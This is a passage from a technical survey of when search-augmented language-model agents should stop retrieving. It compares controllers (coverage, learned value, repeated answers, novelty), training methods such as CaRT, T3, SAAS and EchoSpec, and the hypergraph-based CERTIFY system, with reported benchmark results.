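The average gain over all HotpotQA questions, including those where the agent's own stop stood, was 8.2 points with gold claims and 7.1 with generated ones. The 7.1-point gain may overstate what a deployed system would achieve. Both conditions extended the same number of runs, which suggests that gold claims still determined which runs to extend when generated claims were used. Only 114 of the 511 extended runs on HotpotQA and 14 of the 723 on MuSiQue reached full coverage of the generated claims, so most continued until the budget ran out.

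All these tests used a small pool of paragraphs that included the necessary evidence. When the smaller agent searched all of Wikipedia, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.6% to 10.9%. Even with gold claims, the controller found full coverage on only 6.4% of questions, so it had little effect.

Shorter searches did not reduce the total number of tokens either, because the verifier processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than the shorter searches saved. The verifier processes tokens quickly, though, and in timed runs on 100 HotpotQA questions the generated-claim controller cut the average time from 47 seconds to 41.

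### Learning what further searches are worth

A coverage check looks only at what the agent has already found. Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, trained a controller to predict what the agent could still gain. They ran a search system for ten rounds on each training question and sampled eight answers at each possible stopping point. The average score of those answers is the value of stopping there, and the best score in any later round is the value of continuing. (Their main version blends in the controller's own predictions for later rounds, which makes training less noisy.)

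Suppose the answers score 0.2 after one round, 0.8 after two and 0.5 after three. After the first round, stopping is worth 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.8. After the second, stopping is worth 0.8 and continuing is worth 0.5. The controller predicts both values from the question and the retrieved documents, and stops when the value of stopping exceeds the value of continuing by a margin tuned on validation questions.

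This approach avoids the main flaw of the one-step rule because it gives credit to a search that helps only by making a later one possible. But it is biased towards continuing. It assumes the system will stop at the best later round, which a running system can't reliably identify. It also doesn't penalize searches, so the controller has no direct incentive to skip a harmless one.

Park and colleagues tested the controller on a search system they built around Llama-3.1-8B. On MuSiQue, it used 8.6 rounds instead of ten and raised accuracy from 34.5% to 36.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it used 5.1 rounds and raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.2%. Prompting the language model to decide when to stop took almost the same number of rounds on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 5.0, but left accuracy at 64.9%. The learned controller's advantage there came from choosing better stopping points rather than searching more.

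The gains were much smaller on CoRAG, an existing system whose model was fine-tuned for repeated retrieval. Accuracy rose by 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points on those two question sets and fell by 0.3 on HotpotQA. With 1,000 test questions per set, these differences are only three to six questions and could be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that CoRAG's training made it less sensitive to distracting documents, which would leave less to gain from stopping early.

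They also trained a version of the controller that learned only whether stopping or continuing was better. It scored 33.3% on MuSiQue, below the 34.5% of the fixed ten-round budget. A state where continuing would gain 0.01 gets the same yes-or-no label as one where it would gain 0.80, so the controller doesn't learn which mistakes are worse.

### Stopping when the answer repeats

Kieback and colleagues use a rule, TASR, instead of training a controller. It stops when the model gives the same answer in two consecutive rounds and the estimated chance that the answer is right exceeds 0.25. The estimate comes from the gap between the model's two most likely choices for the first token of its answer. The method still needs 100 questions with known answers for each model to convert that gap into a probability.

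The system it controls is simpler than Search-R1. A search engine ranks the paragraphs once, and each round reveals the next one, so a mistaken early answer can't misdirect the search. The table gives averages for three models on two sets of questions.

| Rule | F1 score | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds for every question | 54.0 | 3.00 |
| TASR | 57.4 | 3.13 |
| Five rounds for every question | 60.5 | 5.00 |
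| Oracle stop | 65.3 | 1.61 |

Linear interpolation between the two fixed budgets gives a score of about 54.4 at 3.13 calls, so TASR gained roughly three points by distributing its calls better. Most of the gain came from Gemma-4-31B, the weakest and most overconfident of the three models. Its score rose by 8.6 points compared with three fixed rounds, while the other two gained 1.5 and 0.2. In nine further tests on larger document collections, the average gain was 0.7 points.

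The repeated-answer signal adapts somewhat to the type of question. With this signal, one model averaged 2.12 calls on HotpotQA questions that compare two things, such as the two-film question, and 2.59 on those that require a chain of facts.

Adding more signals did not help. Kieback and colleagues tried 381 rules on one model and question set, including many that stopped as soon as any of several signals passed. These combined rules stopped too early, because each added signal was another chance to stop by mistake. If two independent signals each pass in half of all rounds, at least one of them passes in three-quarters of rounds.

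### Watching for new documents

Long research runs offer another signal, novelty, which is the share of retrieved documents that the agent has not seen before. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* tracked seven research agents and found that most retrieved nearly all their useful documents early, then kept searching and got results that increasingly repeated what they already had.

RAAC, the controller in that study, is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each round it receives the novelty score, the similarity between recent queries and, where available, the share of the question's criteria that the evidence covers. It can let the agent continue, stop it, or add a new query of its own.

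On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, the controller reduced searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The table shows four of the agents, with the number of searches in brackets.

| Agent | No controller | All signals | Without coverage | Without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 37.9% (77.8) | 47.9% (33.6) | 49.1% (31.3) | 45.6% (18.1) |
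| WebWeaver | 47.8% (75.0) | 51.3% (50.7) | 51.8% (42.1) | 43.2% (25.6) |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% (50.3) | 34.9% (36.8) | 33.9% (35.3) | 26.9% (14.7) |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% (28.3) | 26.4% (27.0) | 24.5% (25.5) | 17.2% (12.3) |

Removing novelty made the controller stop much sooner, and three of the four agents became less accurate than they were with no controller. The controller's instructions may partly explain this, because they count partly covered criteria towards a decision to stop. Removing coverage did far less damage, even though BrowseComp-Plus questions state their criteria. On two other question sets, where a language model had to write the criteria, the four agents usually found more relevant documents without coverage.

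The controller also supplied queries, so these gains did not come from stopping alone. In one run, the agent Tongyi-DR had to identify an actress prosecuted over a play in the early 1970s. Alone, it searched for 89 rounds and gave no answer. With RAAC, the controller guessed that the country was under repressive rule and tried Turkey, then Greece. The agent had the right name by round 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also be more capable than some of the agents it supervised, so part of the improvement could come from a stronger model's help.

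### What each signal misses

Confidence signals fail to detect missing information when the model is confident without it. When Kieback and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, 96.5% of the ratings were 5. Token probabilities are more informative, but relying on them can still end a search too soon. *HALT* tested FLARE, which searches only when the model assigns a low probability to at least one word in its draft. On HotpotQA, FLARE made 79% fewer searches than Self-Ask, and its accuracy was 6.3 percentage points lower. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar reduction in searches barely lowered accuracy, so the size of the reduction is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost.

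A signal based only on the documents can fail differently, by ending the search too early. Kieback and colleagues tried a reranker, a model that scores how relevant a paragraph is to a question. Its score was high enough to stop in the first round on nearly every question, because the first paragraph was usually on the right topic. Stopping the search based on this score lowered F1 by 4 to 14 points.

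Coverage doesn't account for anything missing from the list of claims, and the verifier can also mark claims as supported when they aren't. *HALT* tested this by replacing each question's gold claims with those of another question. The controller still reported full coverage on 19.6% of HotpotQA questions and 3.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, compared with 67.6% and 59.1% with the correct claims.

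A learned value depends on the system and questions that produced its training data. *HALT* reports that its version of Stop-RAG almost never stopped a search at the standard threshold. A lower threshold worked well on 2WikiMultiHopQA but reduced accuracy too much on HotpotQA. However, the comparison is not a fair test of Stop-RAG because this version learned from yes-or-no labels, the kind of target that did worst in Park and colleagues' own experiment.

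Novelty does not show whether new documents are relevant, or whether the agent has finished using the old ones. In one RAAC run, the agent had found the document describing the film it was looking for and was doing a final search to check. The search returned nothing new, so the controller stopped the run before the agent had named the film, and the agent's final answer was wrong. Without the controller, the agent had answered correctly after 37 rounds.

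In another run, the agent found the right actor but kept trying to confirm which university a film director had attended, a fact missing from the collection. The controller let it continue for about 30 more rounds. The run ended after 63 rounds, compared with 32 without the controller.

### Rising costs and questions without an answer

Nearly all these experiments use answerable questions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concern unknown facts, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary details. The correct response to them is to abstain, for example by saying that nobody knows or asking for clarification.

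They measure efficiency in tokens per correct response, counting each token the model writes as one, each token it reads as a quarter, and each search as 500. The table shows the results as they raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy is the average over answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Maximum searches | Accuracy | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
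| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Raising the limit from three searches to 19 almost doubled token use without improving accuracy. Even the first search used more tokens relative to its benefit than the table suggests. Multiplying the last two columns gives about 410 tokens per question with no searches and 2,110 with a limit of one. Accuracy rose by 2.45 percentage points, so each additional correct response took roughly 69,000 tokens.

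Another comparison used only runs that ended correctly. Averaged over six models, these runs made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than needed, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%, a difference that overall accuracy obscures. Xie and colleagues attribute part of this fall to people writing much more often about what they know than about what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that no answer existed. When all the retrieved evidence suggested this, models abstained 89–99% of the time, compared with 16–20% when all of it seemed to support an answer.

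The stopping controllers would probably handle such questions badly. If the film agent were searching an archive with no page on *The Night of Tricks*, it would never find the second date, and a coverage controller would let it search until its budget ran out. A novelty controller would probably stop the search sooner, once it returned only familiar pages, but would still have the agent answer. TASR also returns an answer when its budget runs out, however low the model's confidence. Park and colleagues removed from their training data the states from which neither stopping nor continuing ever scored above zero, so their controller was trained on few hopeless searches.

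Simple instructions can help models decide when to abstain. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was acceptable, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Average token use per correct response fell from 733 to 555.

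## Training an agent to recognise that it has enough evidence

Researchers can retrain an agent to decide when to stop, instead of adding an outside controller that leaves its weights unchanged. This is much like training a halting head together with a looped network. A search agent usually makes this decision in text, as one of its available actions, so training has to make the right action more likely in each state.

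### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning on the final answer. The agent attempts a question and receives a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the decisions in rewarded runs more likely. Search-R1 learned to search this way.

Suppose the film agent finds one date, stops and guesses correctly. It earns the same reward as a run that found both dates, so training reinforces stopping too soon. Finding both dates would earn more on average, but training can pick up this difference only if the agent finds both often enough. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with failures. A wrong answer earns a reward of 0 whether it comes from missing evidence, from documents the agent found but did not use, or from stopping too early.

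This reward also doesn't penalise late stops. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with an answer-only reward and tracked its searches. By step 50 of training, the agent almost never answered without searching. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%.

Trained agents also still stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench's finding that agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) found one cause by adding eight paraphrased copies of a claim to a Wikipedia collection. Search-R1 then searched about 1.9 times on average, down from 2.49, whether the claim was true or false. The agent seems to have learned to stop when a passage states an answer.

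Answer-only rewards also discourage abstention, because abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong guess. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method, its abstention rate on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to 3–14% within 100 training steps.

### CaRT: pairs of runs that differ in one fact

A more direct approach is to show the model examples of good and bad stopping points. But good stopping points tend to come late in ordinary examples, so a model can learn to stop after a certain number of turns without checking whether it has enough evidence. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *CaRT* by using pairs of nearly identical runs.

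Their main experiment uses simulated conversations in which a doctor questions a patient. The researchers built each pair as follows:

1. After every question and answer, they asked another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for a diagnosis 50 times and recorded how often it was right.
2. They looked for a single exchange that raised this success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to that exchange became an example of when to stop.
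3. GPT-4o replaced the decisive question with a different one, and they repeated this until the success rate was below 30%. The altered conversation became an example of when to continue.
4. GPT-4o received each conversation with the correct decision and wrote a reason for it.

Both conversations have the same number of turns, so a model cannot tell them apart by length. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write a reason and decide whether to stop. They also added many shorter conversations labelled "continue", until that label made up 80% of the 4,780 examples. Length therefore still somewhat predicted the label across the whole training set.

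In tests, a separate model asked the questions, and the trained model only decided when to stop. CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions, for conversations of the same average length. The untrained model and a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples did about as well as stopping after a fixed number. CaRT also stopped most often at exactly the decisive exchange, although only 51 test conversations had one.

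"Enough evidence" here means enough for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the diagnosis, and a better diagnostician might need fewer facts. Liu and colleagues removed test conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%, so the results don't show whether CaRT can recognise when more questions won't help.

The mathematics experiment used reasoning traces from Qwen3-1.7B on 2,000 problems. Changing one step of a proof rarely changes the outcome, so the "continue" examples were earlier points in the same traces. These pairs differ in length, so they control for that cue less well than the medical pairs. On AIME 2025, CaRT was more accurate than the base model and ordinary fine-tuning, and used fewer tokens.

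### What the pairs and the written reasons contribute

The paired examples produced the largest improvement in the medical ablations. Liu and colleagues plotted the agent's probability of stopping in three conversations. After ordinary fine-tuning, it rose as the conversation got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said. After training on pairs, it jumped at the exchanges that made a diagnosis possible. These three conversations only illustrate the difference, but it is consistent with the better overall results.

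The effect of the written reasons is less clear. Adding them improved the stopping results and made the probability of stopping change more smoothly. But in a direct test on 102 conversations, half of them altered to remove the decisive fact, the reasons made the model worse at telling the altered conversations from the unaltered ones.

| Model | Correct decisions | Correct with a new classifier |
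|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Trained on pairs, no reasons | 84.9% | 64.5% |
| Trained on pairs with reasons | 66.3% | 77.4% |

For the last column, Liu and colleagues replaced the model's final layer with a simple classifier. They take the improvement as a sign that reasons help the model form more general internal representations. But the classifier's test set had only about 31 conversations, so the gap between 64.5% and 77.4% represents a difference of four conversations.

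Also training the model to state its confidence helped the simpler versions slightly but did not help the full method. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision to stop or continue, made both conversations and mathematical reasoning longer but did not improve accuracy on the mathematics.

### Belief traps

CaRT trains the model on examples that show which decision is right. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward for the final answer and changes which parts of a run the agent learns from. Its agents ask questions to identify something hidden, such as a number or the explanation of a puzzle.

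Let $b(s^*)$ be the probability that the agent gives to the truth $s^*$. Its distance from the truth is

$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*),$$

which is zero when the agent is certain of the truth. A belief trap is a set of beliefs that the agent does not leave once it has entered, and in which another round brings no expected progress:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(b_{t+1}) \mid b_t=b] \ge \Psi(b).$$

A trapped agent need not be settled. Its beliefs can keep changing without getting closer to the truth on average.

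The first theorem gives conditions under which traps exist. It compares the agent with an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs perfectly. It assumes that the agent's updating error grows at least in proportion to $\Psi$ once $\Psi$ is large. Suppose a perfect update could lower $\Psi$ by at most 1 per question, and the agent's error adds half of $\Psi$. Once $\Psi$ exceeds 2, which means the agent gives the truth less than a 14% chance, the error is larger than the greatest possible gain. More questions then make the agent's beliefs less accurate on average, even if an ideal reasoner could learn from the replies.

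Much of the result depends on the assumption that the model's error grows with distance from the truth. Zou and colleagues checked this on one task with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and found that the error did tend to grow this way.

### How a bad ending can discredit a good question

The second theorem concerns credit assignment, or working out which actions deserve the reward. A common training method estimates the chance of success before and after every action, then credits each action with the changes in that estimate that follow it.

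Suppose a good question raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. The agent then falls into a trap and fails, so the estimate drops to 0. If later changes count fully, the question's credit is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and training makes the agent less likely to ask it again. If the run ended where the trap began, the credit would be +0.3.

Zou and colleagues prove that an early action's expected credit is negative if

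$$\kappa\rho > \Delta/L,$$

in the limit where later changes count fully. Here $\Delta$ is the number of steps from the action to the trap, and $L$ is the number of steps spent in the trap. The agent's belief in the truth falls by at least $\rho$ per step on average during the trap, and $\kappa$ is the minimum rate at which the estimated value rises with that belief.

This condition is too strict to explain the example. A probability cannot fall by more than 1 in total, so $\rho L$ is at most 1 and the condition requires $\kappa > \Delta$. But $\Delta$ is at least 1, and $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1 if the estimates stay between 0 and 1, as they should for a reward of 0 or 1. Credit can still turn negative when the condition is not met, as in the example above. Better evidence comes from a measurement on two tasks, where early parts of failed runs received increasingly negative credit and cutting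 the runs short reduced this drift.

### T3: cutting trapped runs out of training

The T3 method ends a training run when the agent appears to have stopped making progress. The signal used to detect this depends on the task. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B with and without T3 under three reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Task | T3 cuts the run when | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
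| Guess a number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identify a circuit | Three turns rule out no candidates | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explain a puzzle | Five replies in a row are "unknown" | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| Estimate film preferences | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
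| Recommend a film | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

The gains range from less than one point to 41 points. T3 also reduced training tokens by up to 34%. In the two film tasks, the signal uses the user's true preferences, which are available in training but not in a running system.

In the circuit task, Zou and colleagues also tried ending runs at random. A 10% chance of stopping at each step raised the score from 61.7 to 69.0, but higher chances cut runs too early, and the score fell to 57.5 at 20% and 13.2 at 50%. Some of T3's benefit may therefore come from shorter runs alone, though stopping after three turns without progress worked much better than the best random rule.

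T3 removes misleading parts of training runs so that the agent learns to ask better questions. It does not directly teach the agent when to stop, and the experiments measure final scores, not stopping errors. T3 also did little to improve a 3-billion-parameter model. Zou and colleagues suggest that weaker models enter traps so early that they can learn little from the remaining part of the run.

### Charging for searches

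Tang and colleagues found that subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each search, the obvious remedy for late stops, lowered accuracy and made training collapse around step 250, as the agent stopped making searches it needed.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives a correct run a bonus based on the share of its steps that pass a check by another model. A search fails the check if the agent could have answered the query from memory, and a step without a search fails if its content is wrong. These failures overlap only partly with late and premature stops, because the check applies to every step. The table shows four versions of the reward for a 3-billion-parameter model.

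| Bonus for avoiding | Accuracy | Searches that were unnecessary | Steps without a search that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Unnecessary searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Wrong steps without a search | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both errors | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Rewarding the agent only for restraint made it skip searches it needed. Rewarding both aims reduced both errors, but left more than twice as many wrong steps as the version that targeted only wrong steps.

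Two methods from 2026 try to penalise only unnecessary searches. *SAAS* has the model attempt each training question with and without search. If at least two attempts without search succeed, it penalises every search. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalises searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt. The penalties apply only to fully correct answers and begin after the agent has learned to search.

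With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS averaged 0.97 searches and 48.7% accuracy, compared with 2.19 searches and 49.8% for HiPRAG. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS was more accurate than HiPRAG and searched less. Applying the penalties from the start of training, rather than later, reduced the smaller model's searches only from 1.13 to 0.95 but lowered its accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%.

*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent give an answer after each search during training. It rewards searches up to the first correct answer, with a larger reward if that answer comes sooner, and penalises most later searches. With this part of the reward, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.36 searches and was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 3.28 searches and 43.3% without it, so reducing late stops did not visibly lower average accuracy.

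Both methods can still reward lucky guesses. If the film agent guesses correctly after finding one date, AutoSearch treats the search for the second date as waste. In SAAS, one lucky short run can set the standard for all the others. Neither study directly measures how often the trained agent stops with insufficient evidence. Accuracy could stay stable even if the agent guesses more, because the model can often answer some questions from memory.

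### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

*EchoSpec* gives full reward for a correct answer only if the agent has retrieved the passage that establishes it. A correct answer without that passage earns 0.25, and a wrong one loses $\lambda = 0.1$. Abstaining earns 1 if the researchers have deleted the evidence and 0 if the question is answerable. Once the agent has the passage, answering beats abstaining whenever its chance of being right exceeds

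$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} = \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 9\%.$$

The penalty is small, but it gives the agent some reason not to guess. Before this stage, the agent learns from example runs by a larger model, which is given the titles of the relevant articles and keeps searching after it finds the copied claims.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle columns are from tests with eight copies of a false claim.

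| Training | Correct answers that became the false claim | Runs that found the key passage | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| Answer-only reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |

With EchoSpec, the agent stopped prematurely less often, since it searched further when there were more copies. But it still missed the key passage in about three-quarters of runs. It also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, only about 10 percentage points less than when the evidence was missing.

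Most of the improvement did not depend on the evidence requirement, since the results with false copies barely changed when any correct answer earned full reward. Leaving out the example runs, however, raised the share of answers that switched to the false claim to 69.4%. Reinforcement learning has few good decisions to strengthen when the agent almost never searches past a repeated claim.

Wang and colleagues replace the single final reward with guidance at every decision. A frozen copy of the model receives the same state as the agent, plus notes on which evidence is missing and whether it is safe to stop. Training moves the agent's choices towards the copy's. With a limit of eight rounds, this raised the average share of required documents found by a 27-billion-parameter agent from 65.5% to 71.4%. Wang and colleagues measured the documents found rather than the stopping decisions, so better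 searches may account for much of the gain.

### How far the training transfers

Liu and colleagues used CaRT to train a model on other diagnoses, then tested it on dermatology cases. It still did better than asking a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin, while ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Liu and Gottron discuss uses in maternal health programmes and disaster response in *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, but the evidence they cite comes from simulated diagnosis conversations. Real patients may give vague or mistaken answers, which the simulation's instructions discourage.

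T3 helped less as the circuit task became less like the one used in training. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 18.5 points with 10 candidate circuits, the number used in training, and by 4.2 points with 30. The harder tasks were still versions of the same puzzle, so the experiments do not test whether training on circuits improves stopping in other tasks, such as web search.

The search agents face a similar limit. SAAS and AutoSearch were trained on two question sets and kept most of their savings on others, but all the tests used the same snapshot of Wikipedia. EchoSpec also worked with two search engines it had not been trained with, but it was not tested on the live web, where rankings change and some pages are written to manipulate them.

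Most of these agents also make only a few searches per question. *KARL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for much longer runs. In one example, the model GLM 4.5 Air kept checking its evidence until it had used all 200 steps and never answered, while the trained agent answered with partial evidence. But some of the trained agent's shorter runs ended too early. On a question that required arithmetic with sports statistics, it kept searching for a ready-made total, then gave up without calculating one from the figures it had found.

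## How the recorded state changes the stopping decision

Training can change how an agent uses its state, but it cannot restore information missing from the state. If two situations require different decisions but have the same record, any stopping rule based only on the record will treat them alike and be wrong in one of them. How a system records its evidence therefore limits how well it can decide when to stop, whichever signal it uses.

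### Facts that count only in combination

One release date is not half an answer to the question of which film came out first. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, describe a search system, CERTIFY, that records such combinations explicitly. It represents the requirements of a question as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items. Each link, or hyperedge, runs from a set of required facts to a further fact that they jointly yield. The film question needs one hyperedge:

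$$\{\text{date of The Genealogy},\ \text{date of The Night of Tricks}\} \to \text{which film came first}.$$

To decide whether its evidence is sufficient, CERTIFY computes a closure. It starts with the facts that the retrieved passages state, adds the conclusion of every hyperedge whose required facts are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. If $S$ is the set of stated facts, $E$ the set of hyperedges, $\mathrm{Req}(r)$ the facts that hyperedge $r$ requires and $h(r)$ its conclusion, each pass computes

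$$X \leftarrow S \cup \{h(r) : r \in E,\ \mathrm{Req}(r) \subseteq X\}.$$

The evidence is sufficient if the final set contains the answer. After the first search in the film run, the set contains one date, and the hyperedge adds nothing. After the second search, the set contains both dates, so the hyperedge adds the comparison. The check takes time proportional to the size of the hypergraph and needs no language model.

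New facts can only enlarge the closure, so evidence that was once sufficient stays sufficient, but the decision to answer is less stable. If a later page dates *The Night of Tricks* to 1985, the requirement has two rival values. CERTIFY has an optional rule that makes it abstain when a rival has as much support as the chosen value. The version that Zhang and Sun tested instead keeps the best-supported value and breaks ties by choosing the one it found first.

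A language model writes the requirements from the question alone. For Lost Gravity, they might be the company that made the ride and then the country where that company is based. CERTIFY fills the first answer into the second requirement before searching for it. For each requirement, it retrieves up to three batches of passages and uses a model to check whether each passage states the answer, stopping at the first batch with a match. If the closure contains the final answer, CERTIFY drops the passages it doesn't need and answers from the rest. Otherwise, it abstains and lists the unmet requirements.

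### What pairwise links leave out

Many graph-based systems record only links between pairs of items. For the film question, such a system would link each date to the verdict. Suppose the question were instead when *The Night of Tricks* came out, and either a studio catalogue or a newspaper review would settle it. The system would again record two facts, each linked to one conclusion, although this question needs only one of the facts and the film comparison needs both.

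Zhang and Sun turn this into a proof. Take a case in which $a$ and $b$ together yield $c$, and replace the hyperedge $\{a,b\} \to c$ with two separate ones, $a \to c$ and $b \to c$. The pairwise links are identical before and after, and so are the question and the facts found. A rule that reads nothing else must make the same decision in both cases. If the system has found only $a$, its evidence is insufficient in the "and" case and sufficient in the "or" case, so the rule is wrong in one of them. If both cases are equally common,

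$$\Pr(\text{error}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{the two cases call for different decisions}).$$

For a system that always holds exactly one of the two facts, no such rule can beat a coin toss.

The proof uses the same question for both cases, but a real question would seldom fit both. For example, a language model that reads "which film came out first" can work out that it needs two dates, whatever the graph looks like. The result shows that the links themselves don't contain this information, so the stopping rule has to get it from somewhere else.

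Zhang and Sun measured the loss on logs of a text adventure game, where the rules determine exactly which earlier actions made a later one possible. The closure found the full set of actions every time. A version with all the pairwise links but no "and" found it in 58.6% of the cases that involved two or more levels of dependence. Ignoring "or" also causes errors. In ProofWriter, a set of logic problems where several rules can yield the same fact, a plan that chose one rule per requirement in advance missed 20.6% of the provable answers, while the closure missed none.

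A record of which names appear together has a related weakness. Suppose only one page gives a certain date, but every pair of names on that page also appears together on some other page. Deleting the page leaves the record unchanged, although the remaining evidence is no longer sufficient. A stopping rule can detect this loss only if the record includes which document supplied which fact.

### A convention for the epistemic state graph

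The epistemic state graph, the structured record that Guha and colleagues propose, has only pairwise edges. Those edges can still carry the missing information. Zhang and Sun point out that a graph with an extra node for each hyperedge, labelled edges and a count of the required facts is equivalent to the hypergraph. Applied to the epistemic state graph, this suggests the following convention:

- Each way of reaching an answer has its own node, with a requirement edge to every claim it needs.
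- That node is satisfied only when all those claims are present.
- The answer needs just one satisfied node.
- The graph reserves a place for each required claim before the system finds it.

If an answer needs two dates, a graph that records only what the agent has found contains one date and one requirement edge after the first search. A rule that stops when every requirement in the graph is met would then stop too early. An open-question node for the missing date prevents this error if an edge connects it to the answer. Storing the number of dates required would also work.

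The order-gap is calculated from a list of numbers that summarizes the graph, so the list must also preserve the distinction between "and" and "or". If it only counts the claims and edges of each type, it can lose that distinction even when the graph preserves it.

### Questions with their evidence removed

To test CERTIFY, Zhang and Sun paired each answerable question with an unanswerable twin. They made the twin by keeping the question and deleting the passages that state a necessary fact, including other statements of it that they found by searching the rest of the collection. They dropped questions that Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B could answer from memory, which removed most of the easily guessed yes-or-no comparisons. A correct decision means answering the original correctly or abstaining on the twin, so a system that always abstains scores 50%.

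The table shows results for two question sets. CERTIFY and the two judges use Qwen3-8B, and Search-R1 uses its own 7-billion-parameter model.

| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct decisions | Twins answered | MuSiQue: correct decisions | Twins answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | 78.7% | 8.2% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| Judge reading CERTIFY's table of matched facts | 75.8% | 14.1% | 61.0% | 7.9% |
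| Judge reading CERTIFY's passages and requirements | 52.9% | 39.8% | 49.2% | 27.2% |
| Search-R1 | 38.2% | 90.4% | 32.1% | 81.5% |
| Search-R1, with Gemini judging its passages | 78.0% | 5.2% | 62.1% | 8.8% |

Search-R1 scores badly mainly because it almost never abstains. When Gemini-2.5-Flash read Search-R1's passages and withheld the answer if they seemed insufficient, it did about as well as CERTIFY. A strong judge reading ordinary text can therefore match the structured record.

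The two Qwen judges, which worked from the same searches, give the clearest comparison of formats. The judge given the passages and a list of requirements did about as well as always abstaining, while the one given a table of the fact each passage supplied did nearly as well as the closure. Most of the benefit therefore came from matching passages to requirements one at a time, and the closure's logic added little. Many of these questions are simple chains, for which the closure only has to check that every item has a match, as *HALT* does with its flat list of claims. Across all the tests, the closure and this simpler check disagreed on 0.5–6.5% of decisions.

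The smaller record also led to better answers. On the answerable questions that CERTIFY chose to answer, Qwen3-8B was right 80.0% of the time when given the certified passages and the derivation, and 56.7% when given everything CERTIFY had retrieved. The derivation helps the model answer because it lists the value found for each requirement. On a subset of these questions, the model was right 74.0% of the time with the certified passages alone and 59.3% with everything retrieved. The larger collection includes all the certified passages, so the gap comes from material that the answer did not need. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed a similar gap, with 89.5% against 73.5%.

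When CERTIFY abstained, it also identified the deleted fact in 87.6% of the cases where Zhang and Sun could trace it, compared with 48.2% for a random choice among the requirements.

### When the requirements or matches are wrong

CERTIFY is guaranteed to have sufficient evidence whenever it answers, but only if the search retrieves the necessary passages and the requirements and every match between a passage and a requirement are correct. It retrieved the necessary passages for 95.1% of questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 52.8% in MuSiQue. In the twin test, it correctly answered 28.4% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, compared with 45.7% for Search-R1, partly because it often abstained.

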